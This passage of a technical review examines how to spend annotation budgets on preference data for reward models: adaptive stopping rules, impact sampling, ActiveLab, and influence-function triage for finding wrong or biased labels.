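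Khetan and Oh's algorithm first collects a few labels for every item. It accepts an answer when the weighted vote is clear and carries the remaining items into later rounds, which collect more labels per item. Their proof assumes that the team knows how difficulty is distributed and can measure the average difficulty of the remaining items exactly, though the simulations estimated that average from the votes.

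Adaptivity should help because preference data varies in difficulty. But budgets of hundreds of labels per item are far beyond normal practice, and both formulas become infinite if annotators split exactly evenly on any comparison. Some comparisons will never have a reliable majority label.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Bandit methods can also choose which candidates to compare. In a dueling bandit, each arm is a candidate, such as a response, and the team learns only which of two candidates won. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) analyzes repeated duels using the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler starts with m dollars, gains or loses one at a time, and stops at zero or m + 1. Each duel therefore follows a version of the lead rule in which one candidate needs a single net win and the other needs m.

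Tournaments spread the comparisons over more candidates. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* compares several such methods in simulations where each of 100 items has a hidden score. Swiss InfoGain, the most successful at limited budgets, is based on Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar results. It favors pairs with a high P(1 − P), where P is the estimated probability that one item beats the other. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 for a 90–10 match.

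Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley-Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the hidden scores more accurately than Swiss InfoGain. Since 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, the random method had by then compared each pair about 3.5 times on average. Much of its budget therefore went to repeat labels chosen at random rather than for their value.

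Swiss InfoGain assigns labels to even matches for a different reason than the lead rule does. One vote on an even match is weak evidence of which item most people prefer, but combined with the two items' other matches, it helps place both on a common scale. The team doesn't need to determine the preferred item in each match before moving on.

Like Goldberger and Rudi's simulations, this one tests ranking a fixed set of candidates, not training a reward model. It also allows any two items to be compared, whereas annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. A prompt with two responses has only one pair to compare, so a tournament would require generating many responses per prompt.

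### Batches, delays and comparisons that stay tied

Stopping rules work one label at a time, but annotation companies usually handle work in batches. Batching needn't waste labels under the lead rule. A lead of two can occur only after an even number of votes, so a team can buy labels in pairs. For a lead of three, it can buy three labels and then two at a time.

Delay is harder to avoid. At p = 0.7, 42% of comparisons are still tied after the first pair of labels, 18% after the second and 7% after the third. Each round has to wait for its slowest annotators, and Karger and colleagues note that some jobs on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform take a very long time to finish. With a fixed plan, the team can send out all the work at once. Tournaments have the same disadvantage, because each round's pairings depend on earlier results.

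If labeling stops at a fixed lead of m, an evenly split comparison takes m² labels on average, or four for a lead of two and 25 for a lead of five. Labeling eventually stops, but either response is equally likely to win. With a lead of two, the average of four labels is so close to the 3.45 needed for an ordinary comparison at p = 0.7 that the team may not notice anything unusual.

A rule that guarantees accuracy can instead fail to stop. Abraham and colleagues prove in their 2013 paper that if a rule's error rate is at most 5% on every item with a true majority, however slight, it will stop on an evenly split item at most 10% of the time. The votes on an evenly split item look almost the same as those on an item with a tiny majority, where about half of all stops would give the wrong answer. To keep the error rate at most 5%, the rule can therefore stop only about 10% of the time on either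 item.

A cap on labels per comparison solves this but lowers accuracy slightly. At p = 0.7, adding a cap of six labels to a rule that requires a lead of two reduces the average from 3.45 labels to 3.19. If a coin toss settles the remaining ties, accuracy falls from 0.845 to 0.819. The team could instead drop the tied comparisons or train on them with a soft label of 0.5.

When the number of labels is capped, the required lead should also shrink as the limit approaches. Li and colleagues prove that the best stopping threshold never rises as labels accumulate. For example, if one answer already leads and only one label remains, the team should stop, because that label's knowledge gradient is zero.

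## Choosing between a repeat label and a new item

A team can use a stopping rule to decide when to stop labeling an item, but not to decide whether the next label would be more useful on an unlabeled item. The knowledge gradient can compare the two options, but it is designed to maximize correct labels, so it always selects a new item when new items are free. Two years after comparing single and repeated labeling, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) ranked labeled and unlabeled items together in *Re-Active Learning*, aiming to choose the label that would most improve the trained model.

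### Why uncertainty sampling gets stuck

Uncertainty sampling, a common way to choose items for labeling, selects the item whose label the current model predicts with the least confidence. Normally it selects only from unlabeled items. When Lin and colleagues also let it select labeled items, it often selected the same item repeatedly.

The loop starts when the most uncertain item already has a label. A new annotator will probably agree with that label, so the majority stays the same. The model then trains on the same data and makes the same predictions, which leaves the same item at the top of the list.

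An obvious fix is to include the uncertainty that remains after the votes. Lin and colleagues ranked items by

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{model entropy} + \alpha \times \text{label entropy}$$

where label entropy comes from the probability that the majority is right. Both entropies run from 0 for certainty to 1 for even odds. If labels are right 75% of the time, label entropy is 1 for an unlabeled item and 0.81 for an item with one label. With α close enough to 1, this difference decides everything and the policy never repeats a label.

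In simulations with 90 features per item, α = 0.1 worked best, but this setting can still keep choosing the same item for repeat labels. An item to which the model assigns 50–50 odds scores at least 0.9, no matter how many votes it has. It therefore outranks every new item for which the model gives one answer a probability above about 69%.

Expected error reduction, which estimates how much each possible label would lower the model's error, can also get stuck relabeling the same item. Like the knowledge gradient, it gives an item with a large majority an expected gain of zero. If the estimated gain from every new item is slightly negative, the method keeps choosing that item.

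### Impact sampling

Lin and colleagues' alternative, impact sampling, favors the label that could change the model's predictions most. It scores a candidate item as follows:

1. Train the model on the current majority labels.
2. Retrain it as if the item's label were positive, and again as if it were negative. Each time, count the share of predictions that change on a sample of items.
3. If a single vote couldn't produce the supposed label, divide that share by the number of votes needed to flip the majority.
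4. Take the larger of the two results.

Suppose one item has a 2–0 vote, and flipping its label would change 3% of predictions. Flipping it takes three opposing votes, so the item scores 3% / 3 = 1%. A second item has only one vote, and flipping its label would change 2.4% of predictions. That takes two opposing votes, so the second item scores 1.2% and gets the next label. An item's score shrinks as the lead of one label over the other grows, which normally breaks the loop. But a comparison that divides annotators evenly never builds up a lead, so its score may stay high.

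Taking the larger count is deliberately optimistic. One could instead weight the two counts by the probability of each answer, but a model trained on noisy labels can get those probabilities badly wrong. The optimistic score, however, does not account for how unlikely an outcome is. With 75% accurate labels, for example, the next three votes on a 2–0 item all go against the majority only about 6% of the time. Because optimism favors repeats, Lin and colleagues used the optimistic score only for labeled items in their simulations and the weighted average for new ones.

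Scoring every item would mean retraining the model twice per item for each label bought, so at most seven candidates were scored at a time: the most uncertain unlabeled item, the most uncertain labeled item, and the top choices of five versions of the weighted entropy rule.

### How well impact sampling worked

The main simulations used 250 random datasets, each with two classes of items. A quarter of the labels were wrong, the budget was 1,000 labels, and new items never ran out. With 90 features, logistic regression was significantly more accurate when trained on labels chosen by impact sampling than on labels chosen by any other policy. Results were similar with 30 to 70 features, but with 10 features the task was so easy that all policies did about equally well.

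Lin and colleagues then used real labels from two projects. In the relation extraction project, crowdworkers had judged whether each of 2,000 sentences stated that someone was born in a particular place. Impact sampling did significantly better than the alternatives on this dataset. On 3,937 images from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxies by shape, its advantage was not statistically significant. Each sentence had 1,013 features, while each image had 62. These results fit the 2014 finding that repeats help logistic regression mainly when items have many features, but two datasets are too few to confirm it.

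Choosing 1,000 labels for relation extraction took over seven hours, or about 26 seconds per label. Lin and colleagues note that a worker would need about as long to provide each label. Uncertainty sampling chose 1,000 in three and a half minutes.

Impact sampling is appealing for preference data because it selects labels that would do a lot of damage if they were wrong. A single label that supports many of the model's predictions is a good candidate to repeat. But the method can't distinguish large changes that improve the predictions from those that make them worse.

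Counting changed predictions may also be too coarse for a reward model. One label among 40,000 will rarely change which response scores higher in any other comparison, so most candidates would have a count of zero. Wrong labels tend to shrink the gap between two responses' scores before they reverse it, so measuring the average change in these gaps would probably distinguish candidates better.

### ActiveLab

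Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, avoid retraining for each candidate. Their method trains the model once per round, scores every item, and buys one label for each of the lowest-scoring items. For an item that already has labels, the score estimates the probability that its combined label is correct:

$$s = \frac{w_M\, m + \bar{w}\,\frac{1}{K} + \sum_j w_j a_j}{w_M + \bar{w} + \sum_j w_j}$$

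This is a weighted average of three kinds of estimate. The model's probability for the combined label is m. The uniform term, 1/K, is each answer's probability if all K answers are equally likely. For each annotator j who voted, a_j is P if the vote matches the combined label and (1 − P)/(K − 1) if it doesn't, where P is how often a typical annotator chooses the combined label. An annotator's weight, w_j, is 1 for perfect agreement with others and 0 for agreement no better than always guessing the most common answer. The model's weight depends on its agreement with the combined labels, and the uniform term gets the average annotator's weight.

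For a new item, the formula leaves out the annotators and uses the model's most probable answer. Old and new items therefore get scores on the same scale. Suppose there are two possible answers, all weights are equal, and P = 0.8:

| Item | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 vote, model gives each answer 50% | (0.5 + 0.5 + 5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) / 12 | 0.50 |
| One label, model gives it 30% | (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.53 |
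| New item, model gives one answer 70% | (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.60 |
| 2–1 vote, model gives the majority 70% | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 5 | 0.60 |
| One label, model gives it 70% | (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.67 |

Annotators first relabel items whose only label disagrees with the model's prediction, then label new items, and finally relabel items whose only label agrees with the prediction.

ActiveLab can keep requesting labels for a comparison whose votes are split 5–5. Goh and Mueller included the uniform term partly to steer labels away from items that already have many conflicting votes, and this works when there are many possible answers. With ten possible answers and a model probability of 50%, a 5–5 item scores 0.39 and a new item scores 0.30, so the new item is labeled first. With only two possible answers, both items score 0.5, the lowest possible score, and further votes don't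 raise it if they stay evenly split. ActiveLab therefore also needs a cap on votes per comparison.

ActiveLab uses cross-validation, so the model never scores an item it trained on. Cross-validation hurt Ipeirotis and colleagues' model-uncertainty score, but ActiveLab avoids this problem by comparing the prediction with the votes. ActiveLab can estimate the weights only from items with at least two labels, so a team with a singly labeled dataset must buy some repeat labels first.

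### Tests against other policies

Goh and Mueller compared ActiveLab with several alternatives on two classification tasks that included both labeled and unlabeled items. One task used robot sensor readings and simulated annotators who were wrong 15% of the time, and the other used photographs and human labels. ActiveLab produced the most accurate models on both.

They also tested it on relabeling alone, against the method from *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*. That method ranks items by the cross-entropy between their labels and the model's predictions, minus the entropy of the predictions. The first quantity is large when the model gives the labels a low probability, and subtracting the second moves ambiguous items down the list. For a comparison with one label and a reward margin g, the score simplifies to

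$$-g\,\sigma(-g)$$

This is 1.98 at a margin of −2.2, zero at a margin of zero, and −0.22 at a margin of 2.2. Ranking by it gives almost the same order as ranking by margin, lowest first, so subtracting the entropy makes little difference when there are only two answers. The entropy term also had a smaller effect on chest X-rays, where the label was yes or no.

Active label cleaning aims to correct labels, which may not be the same as improving the model. On photographs with 30% of labels wrong, using its score to choose which ones to relabel raised a model's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%. A standard active-learning score raised accuracy to 68.3% with the same budget, although it corrected far fewer labels.

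In Goh and Mueller's relabeling test, which used 2,000 robot readings and labels that were wrong 20% of the time, ActiveLab produced better models than active label cleaning. The comparison was somewhat unfair to active label cleaning, which normally keeps requesting labels for an item until one answer has a majority, but here got one label per item in each round. That method also used simple majority votes, while ActiveLab weighted annotators by reliability.

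Totakura and colleagues tested ActiveLab independently with real crowdworkers and got more mixed results. It did significantly better than random selection on consumer complaints but not on film plots. On news articles, its advantage was significant at three of the four budgets they tried. ActiveLab took roughly 80 to 110 seconds to choose each batch, compared with about 15 to 40 minutes for two methods that search for the best annotator for each item.

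### When repeats are worth allowing

Goh and Mueller also compared ActiveLab with a policy that labeled only the most uncertain new items, varying the error rate of the simulated annotators on the robot data. ActiveLab, which allows repeats, never did worse, and its advantage grew as errors became more common. They concluded that repeats are vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. Preference labels may often be about that noisy, judging by how often annotators disagree.

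The ActiveLab paper presents this as contrary to Lin and colleagues' 2014 paper, in which single labeling often won. But the 2014 experiments applied the same relabeling rule to every item, while ActiveLab chooses which items to repeat. The 2016 simulations suggest that this difference matters, because well-chosen repeats beat single labels even for logistic regression, which had mostly done better with single labels in 2014.

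The two results also conflict less than they seem to. Goh and Mueller's model was a collection of randomized decision trees, and the 2014 paper had already found that tree-based models benefit from repeats. The robot dataset had only 2,000 training items, 500 of them labeled at the start, whereas the 2014 simulations had an unlimited supply of items, and single labeling did better in them at large budgets. The 20% threshold therefore comes from conditions that favor repeats. When training a reward model with plenty of cheap new comparisons available, repeats may become worthwhile only at a higher error rate.

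### Asking the same annotator again

Deep Active Re-Labeling reserves 20% of the budget for repeats, which avoids a direct comparison between old and new items. Forhad and Shi find suspect labels with a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin. In early rounds, the method mostly relabels items near the boundary between classes, then gradually shifts toward items whose labels don't fit those of similar items. It relabels each item at most three times.

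With 30% of labels wrong, Forhad and Shi's method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for relabeling random items. With 10% wrong, the methods differed little. Forhad and Shi also tested errors that follow a pattern, such as mistaking a 7 for a 1. After 50 rounds, their method reached 84.9%, ActiveLab 83.7%, and labeling only new items 70.1%. ActiveLab had been ahead at rounds 25 and 35, so the evidence for relabeling is stronger than the evidence for this particular method.

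All the repeat labels came from the same simulated annotator. To justify this, Forhad and Shi model the number of wrong answers on an item with a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare, independent events. With an error rate of 0.3, their formula gives a 0.3% chance of three wrong answers. But the formula treats 0.3 as the expected total number of errors, when it is the error rate for each answer. Even if the answers were independent, all three would be wrong 2.7% of the time, and a majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time.

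They also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several annotators with the same average error rate. This is true of a single answer but not of repeated answers to the same question. An annotator who is always wrong about the same 30% of items has an average error rate of 30%, but asking them again would never correct those errors.

Errors are plausibly independent when they are slips, such as pressing the wrong key. Independence is much less plausible when an annotator misunderstands the instructions or consistently prefers longer responses, and a malicious annotator can give the same false label again.

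### What retraining would cost

Impact sampling was slow even with logistic regression, and retraining a large reward model for each candidate would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues report that one training run of their 70-billion-parameter reward model took 30 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, or 240 processor-hours. At the mid-October rental price of $2.74 per processor-hour in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), that run would cost about $660. Seven candidates with two retrainings each would cost about $9,200 for every label bought, while Liu and colleagues' annotators took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes to label each comparison.

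ActiveLab would be much cheaper because it retrains only once per round. With the five-fold cross-validation that Goh and Mueller used, each round takes five training runs, each on 80% of the data, for a total of about $2,600. This is affordable when buying thousands of labels per round. Smaller reward models cost less to train. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) found that reported training compute ranged from a few processor-hours to several thousand.

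Choosing comparisons with a much smaller model can reduce retraining time. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) converts each response once into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from the text, and trains a small reward model on those numbers. Training on 10,000 comparisons took 8 seconds with decision trees, compared with 4,755 seconds for a reward model with two billion parameters. Retraining the decision trees fourteen times would take under two minutes. With very noisy labels, the small models did at least as well as the larger one. But on data about helpfulness, the larger model gained more from better and more plentiful labels, so a small model may misjudge which labels would help the larger one.

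Another option is to estimate the result of retraining. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *Making Look-Ahead Active Learning Strategies Feasible with Neural Tangent Kernels*, treat a trained network as approximately linear in small changes to its parameters. The predictions after adding an item are then roughly

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) \approx f(x) + \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X, X)^{-1}\big(Y - f(X)\big)$$

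where X contains the training items and the new one, Y contains their labels, and Θ measures how strongly training on one item moves the prediction for another. This was over 100 times faster than actual retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues used it only to choose new items, but reversing an existing label should be even easier to evaluate, since it changes Y and leaves Θ alone. They tested it on image classifiers with a squared-error loss, so a reward model would need a version for the Bradley-Terry loss. Even a hundredfold saving would leave the 70-billion-parameter example at about $92 per label. Gradient-based influence estimates avoid retraining too.

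Lin and colleagues suggest continuing training from the current model instead of starting from scratch. Buying labels in batches also spreads the compute for each training run over more labels, and Zhao and Jun used batches of 50 comparisons in their preference experiments. Those experiments couldn't test repeat labels because HH-RLHF has one fixed label per comparison. MultiPref would allow this, but nobody appears to have used it to test impact sampling or ActiveLab on a reward model.

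## Ranking reward-model comparisons by influence

Retraining a large reward model to measure the effect of one label takes too much compute to repeat for thousands of comparisons. An influence function estimates that effect from a model the team has already trained. The team can then rank comparisons by both how likely the label is to be wrong and how much a wrong label would affect the model.

### The influence function

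A gradient describes how a loss changes as each of a model's parameters changes. The influence function uses v, the gradient of the loss on a small validation set of trusted comparisons, and ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss on one training comparison.

Suppose the team gives that comparison slightly more weight in training. The parameters shift to fit it better, but the other comparisons resist. The Hessian, H, measures this resistance. It is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it is large in directions where a small shift would fit the other comparisons much worse. The validation loss then changes at the rate

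$$\text{influence} = -\,v^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell$$

A positive influence means that the comparison raises the validation loss, so the model would probably be better without it. Removing one of n training comparisons changes the validation loss by about −influence/n. Since n is the same for every comparison, dividing by it doesn't affect the ranking.

### What flipping a label changes

For a reward model, the loss on a comparison with reward margin g is −log σ(g). Its gradient is −σ(−g)∇g. If the label were reversed, the loss would be −log σ(−g), with gradient σ(g)∇g. The difference between the two gradients is

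$$\sigma(g)\nabla g + \sigma(-g)\nabla g = \nabla g$$

because σ(g) and σ(−g) always add up to 1. Flipping a label therefore changes the training gradient by exactly the gradient of the reward difference, however confident the model is about that comparison. Leaving out the factor 1/n again, the flip changes the validation loss by about −vᵀH⁻¹∇g.

Removing a comparison has a smaller effect than flipping its label, because it takes away only the current label's remaining contribution to the gradient, σ(−g)∇g. At a margin of 2.2, where the model gives the label a 90% chance of being right, flipping it changes the validation loss ten times as much as removing it. A ranking based on removal would put this comparison near the bottom, even if the model agrees with the label only because it trained on it.

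### The triage score

To decide which comparisons get extra labels, a team can multiply the chance of an error by the size of its effect:

$$\text{triage score} = P(\text{label is wrong}) \times \left| v^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla g \right|$$

If a model has two parameters, a Hessian H with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and a validation gradient ∇g = (1, 1), then multiplying ∇g by H⁻¹ divides its first entry by 4 and leaves the second unchanged.

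| Comparison | ∇g | H⁻¹∇g | Size of the flip's effect | P(wrong) | Triage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Flipping the label on comparison B would change the validation loss twice as much as flipping the label on comparison A, but A's label is three times as likely to be wrong, so A gets the next label.

The absolute value discards the sign of vᵀH⁻¹∇g. The sign is positive in both rows, so flipping either label would lower the validation loss, which is some evidence that the labels are wrong. Ignoring the sign makes sense if the team gets its error probabilities elsewhere and trusts the validation set to show how much a label matters but not which answer is right.

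With one label per comparison, a team might estimate the error probability from the reward model's margin, as σ(−g). The triage score is then σ(−g)|vᵀH⁻¹∇g|, which is the size of the ordinary influence. Ranking by ordinary influence is therefore already a form of triage, but its error probabilities come from the model trained on those same labels. Estimating them from second votes, annotators' records or other models can add information that the reward model lacks.

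Yeh and Li compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, none based on influence. They got the highest average reward on all four datasets by removing comparisons in which most of six public reward models scored the rejected response above the chosen one.

A single error rate for the whole dataset would not help, because the ranking would then depend only on the size of the effect. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that annotators disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. Its estimates of the share of wrong labels range from 3.58% in HelpSteer to 38.97% in HH-RLHF.

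As with the other rankings, a comparison that divides annotators evenly can stay near the top, so the team needs a cap on votes.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues ran the most detailed test of influence on reward models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, by training only a small set of added parameters called adapters. The adapters still had 42 million parameters, far too many to invert the Hessian directly.

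They used an approximation called DataInf, which averages many simple inverses instead of inverting the average:

$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( I - \frac{u_i u_i^{\top}}{\lambda + u_i^{\top} u_i} \right)$$

Here uᵢ is the gradient for training comparison i, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The calculation then requires only dot products between gradients. Storing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons would take almost 16 terabytes, so Min and colleagues compressed each one. They shuffled its entries, randomly reversed some of their signs, and summed them into 65,536 bins. This approximately preserves the dot products and cuts the storage to 24 gigabytes.

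Compressing the gradients for 100,000 comparisons took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours. The two methods' scores had a correlation of at least 0.93. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 processor, 11.1 hours on one would cost about $30, so computing cost is not a serious obstacle for a model of this size.

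To test whether the scores can be used to find bad labels, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses. In a separate test, they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic responses, which flatter users or agree with them too readily. Each validation set contained comparisons without the bias being tested. The length set had 2,629 in which annotators chose the shorter response, and the sycophancy set had 171 in which they chose the less sycophantic one.

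| Ranking method | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy | Share to recheck to find 80% of flips, length | Same, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 | 37% | 52% |
| Model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 | 65% | 71% |
| Random order | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |

AUC here is the chance that a flipped label ranks above an unflipped one. The last two columns follow from the error rates that Min and colleagues report. Influence clearly beat the simpler method of ranking by the model's confidence, which is the same as ranking by reward margin. It also beat two measures of distance from the validation examples. At the same rate of false alarms, it found more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did when asked to judge the responses directly.

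Rechecking still takes a lot of annotation, since only about one in seven rechecked labels in the length test would be a flipped one. The test also favored influence ranking, because Min and colleagues knew which bias they had added and chose validation sets that opposed it.

They then ranked the original HH-RLHF labels without adding any bias. Four annotators, two of whom wrote the paper, judged the 100 comparisons with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones without seeing the original labels. With the validation set of shorter responses, they disagreed with 47 of the top-ranked labels and 13 of the random ones, a ratio of 3.6. With the less sycophantic set, they disagreed with 55 of the top-ranked labels and 33 of the random ones, a ratio of only 1.7.

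### Guiding annotators

A team can try to correct a labeler's habits instead of correcting labels one at a time. Min and colleagues simulated this with an expert, Alice, who labels 432 comparisons, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both judge responses by a weighted sum of their HelpSteer2 ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Bob uses the wrong weights.

The method trains a reward model on Bob's labels and computes each label's influence on the loss over Alice's comparisons. It treats the more harmful half of Bob's labels as suspect, trains a linear classifier to separate them from the rest using the four ratings, and gives Bob the classifier's weights. Across five versions of Bob, average agreement with Alice rose by 15.8 percentage points from 73%. The reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2 points. About 50 labels from Alice were enough to improve Bob's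 weights.

The simulation involved no people and leaves out much of what makes annotators hard to train. For example, Alice and Bob always agree on how correct or verbose a response is, and Bob adopts his new weights perfectly. Real annotators would probably review a few of their most harmful labels and change their habits less consistently.

### The missing experiment

Min and colleagues collected new human labels for high-influence comparisons but did not report training a model on them. For their retraining experiment, they instead automatically flipped the most harmful labels in the datasets they had biased. Flipping 9.84% of labels in the length dataset raised accuracy from 49.9% to 64.1% on comparisons where annotators chose the shorter response, but lowered it from 44.9% to 38.1% on the others.

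This is weak evidence that correcting high-influence labels improves a reward model. The larger gain was on the same comparisons used to choose which labels to flip. On both groups together, even the model trained without added bias was right about 49% of the time, no better than chance. The sycophancy results look better. Accuracy on the two groups together rose from about 64% to 70%, but those groups contain only 321 comparisons.

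As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested the full process of ranking comparisons by influence, buying new human labels for the top ones, retraining the reward model, and comparing the result with spending the same money another way. In the closest work, Liu and colleagues instead look for comparisons similar to ones the reward model gets wrong, and Xu and colleagues look for comparisons with low margins.

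MultiPref already has four labels per comparison, so testing this would be inexpensive. A team could train a reward model on one label per comparison, reveal the other three for the comparisons with the highest triage scores, and retrain. Repeating this with the same number of labels revealed for low-margin or random comparisons would show whether influence is a better way to choose comparisons to relabel.

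### Removing comparisons by influence

Most related work removes comparisons instead of relabeling them. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a small reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries. They solved for H⁻¹v with the conjugate gradient method, which avoids building the full Hessian, rather than using DataInf. Removing the most harmful 10% of comparisons raised accuracy by up to 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant with 1,000 test comparisons.

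They also tried gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. It was about as good as random removal at finding harmful comparisons, but better than influence at finding helpful ones. Dropping the Hessian can reverse the order of two comparisons. In the worked example, the effect of flipping A would become 2 and that of flipping B would stay at 1, so A would wrongly appear more influential.

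The comparisons that look most helpful may not be the best ones to train on. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied MultiPref, used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant directly on comparisons with the same Bradley-Terry loss but no separate reward model. They divided 5,000 comparisons into three equal groups by influence and continued training on each group.

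The most harmful group made the model worse on test comparisons, as expected. The most helpful group improved test loss at first, but the model then overfitted, widening the margins on a few comparisons while narrowing them on many others. Only the middle group gave steady improvement. The team attributes this to variation in annotators' tastes, which makes the validation gradient an imperfect guide to what people prefer. This suggests that a very large influence score can reflect a quirk of the validation set, although the experiment tested which comparisons to keep, not which to relabel.

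Influence scores took almost ten hours to compute for a model with about one billion parameters. A shortcut took five minutes. It trains a second model on the validation set, measures how much lower that model's loss is than the first model's on each comparison, and combines this difference with the first model's margin. Between 70% and 78% of the comparisons it selected were also selected using influence scores.

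### Finding errors without a validation set

Self-influence measures a comparison's effect on its own loss, so it needs no trusted validation set. For a reward model, its size is σ(−g)² times ∇gᵀH⁻¹∇g, where g is the margin. The first factor is 0.81 at a margin of −2.2 and 0.01 at a margin of 2.2, so the highest scores go to labels that contradict the model's prediction, especially on unusual comparisons. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) tested self-influence on image classification with 10% of labels wrong. Many of the top-ranked images were oddly drawn digits, such as a "3" that looked more like an "8". The ranking is therefore useful for finding doubtful items, but an unusual item can rank highly even if its label is correct.

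Another approach changes the training loss to reduce the influence of suspect labels. Under the standard loss, a label has more influence on the gradient the more strongly the model's preference contradicts it. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, prove that this influence does not fall to zero under DPO or any of the four variants they examined. Their own loss multiplies a label's influence by σ(g)^γ, where g is the model's margin in favor of the labeled preference. With their default of γ = 2, this reduces a flipped label's influence from 0.9 to 0.009 at a margin of −2.2. A correct label loses influence in the same way if the model's preference strongly contradicts it.

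After training, the method flags the labels to which the model gives the lowest probability. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, 93% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the method found only about 55% of the flips. On HH-RLHF, it estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong, and removing the flagged comparisons improved assistants trained with several methods. In many of these comparisons, however, both responses gave information that the assistant should have withheld, a problem that buying another label would not fix.

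Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why no method can find every flip from single labels. Honest annotators sometimes choose the response that most people like less, and a single label doesn't show whether that happened or someone flipped it. Even if the true score gap is known, and flipped and honest labels are equally common, the best possible test is wrong with probability

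$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|\text{gap}|}}$$

This is 0.30 for a gap of 0.85 and 0.10 for a gap of 2.2. To identify every flip in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the gaps would have to be around 11.5 or more, at which annotators would almost never disagree.

Flips are harder to confirm when they are rare. Suppose one label in ten is flipped at random, and the true model gives a particular label only a 30% chance of being an honest answer. The probability that this label was flipped is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%. If the model gives it a 10% chance instead, the probability of a flip is still only 50%. This is a good reason to ask another annotator instead of reversing the label automatically, although close comparisons may need many votes.

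Luo and colleagues' method reverses labels automatically, but only where the model's predictions strongly contradict them. The resulting assistant's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. A team could use a method like this to correct the clearest errors and save its human labels for uncertain comparisons.

### Choosing the validation set

Influence scores measure harm only to the validation loss, so the ranking depends heavily on which comparisons the team trusts for validation. In Min and colleagues' length test, using a validation set in which annotators had chosen the longer responses lowered the AUC from 0.800 to 0.202. The flipped labels, which also favored longer responses, ranked among the most helpful. A validation set from HelpSteer2, with different kinds of prompts, gave an AUC of 0.620.

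The size of the validation set mattered less. About 50 well-chosen comparisons were enough to find most of the length bias that could be found with 2,629. But that result is for a known bias, and a general validation set may contain groups of comparisons whose gradients oppose each other and partly cancel when averaged.

A team can check for this by splitting the validation set in half at random and ranking the training comparisons with each half. If the two rankings share few comparisons near the top, the scores mostly reflect which examples happened to be in each half. This check won't detect a consistent bias in the choice of validation examples. That bias shows up after retraining, when accuracy rises on comparisons like those in the validation set and falls on others, as it did in Min and colleagues' retraining experiment.

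### When the approximation is poor

The influence formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that small changes around it are predictable. Large neural networks don't meet these conditions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small image networks but often wrong for very deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings and the choice of test examples.

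*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed consistently poorly on three tasks. Simply matching examples by the model's internal representations worked better. Methods with and without the Hessian gave similar results, so a more elaborate approximation may not be worth the extra computation. Min and colleagues successfully used influence to find biased labels, which shows that it can still be useful for ranking, but they could not compare their scores with exact influence, which is infeasible to compute for a model of that size.

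The team can check the ranking by flipping a few dozen labels from different parts of it, one at a time, and retraining a small model after each flip. If the measured changes in validation loss correlate poorly with the predicted changes, the team should not use the ranking. One retraining run per flip is not enough, because the random starting point and the order of the data can change the loss more than one label does. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) therefore checks influence estimates against a measure that starts from the trained model, which avoids this randomness. Its code can handle language models with 7 billion parameters on four A100 GPUs.

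### Groups of wrong labels

Influence is calculated for one comparison at a time, so it can miss several wrong labels that support one another. Suppose 20 comparisons show the same difference between responses, and 18 of the labels are wrong. A model that learns only from these comparisons will favor the wrong response by a margin of log(18/2), or 2.2. It will give each wrong label a 10% chance of being an error and each correct label a 90% chance. If the team uses these probabilities to decide which labels to check first, it will start with the two correct ones.

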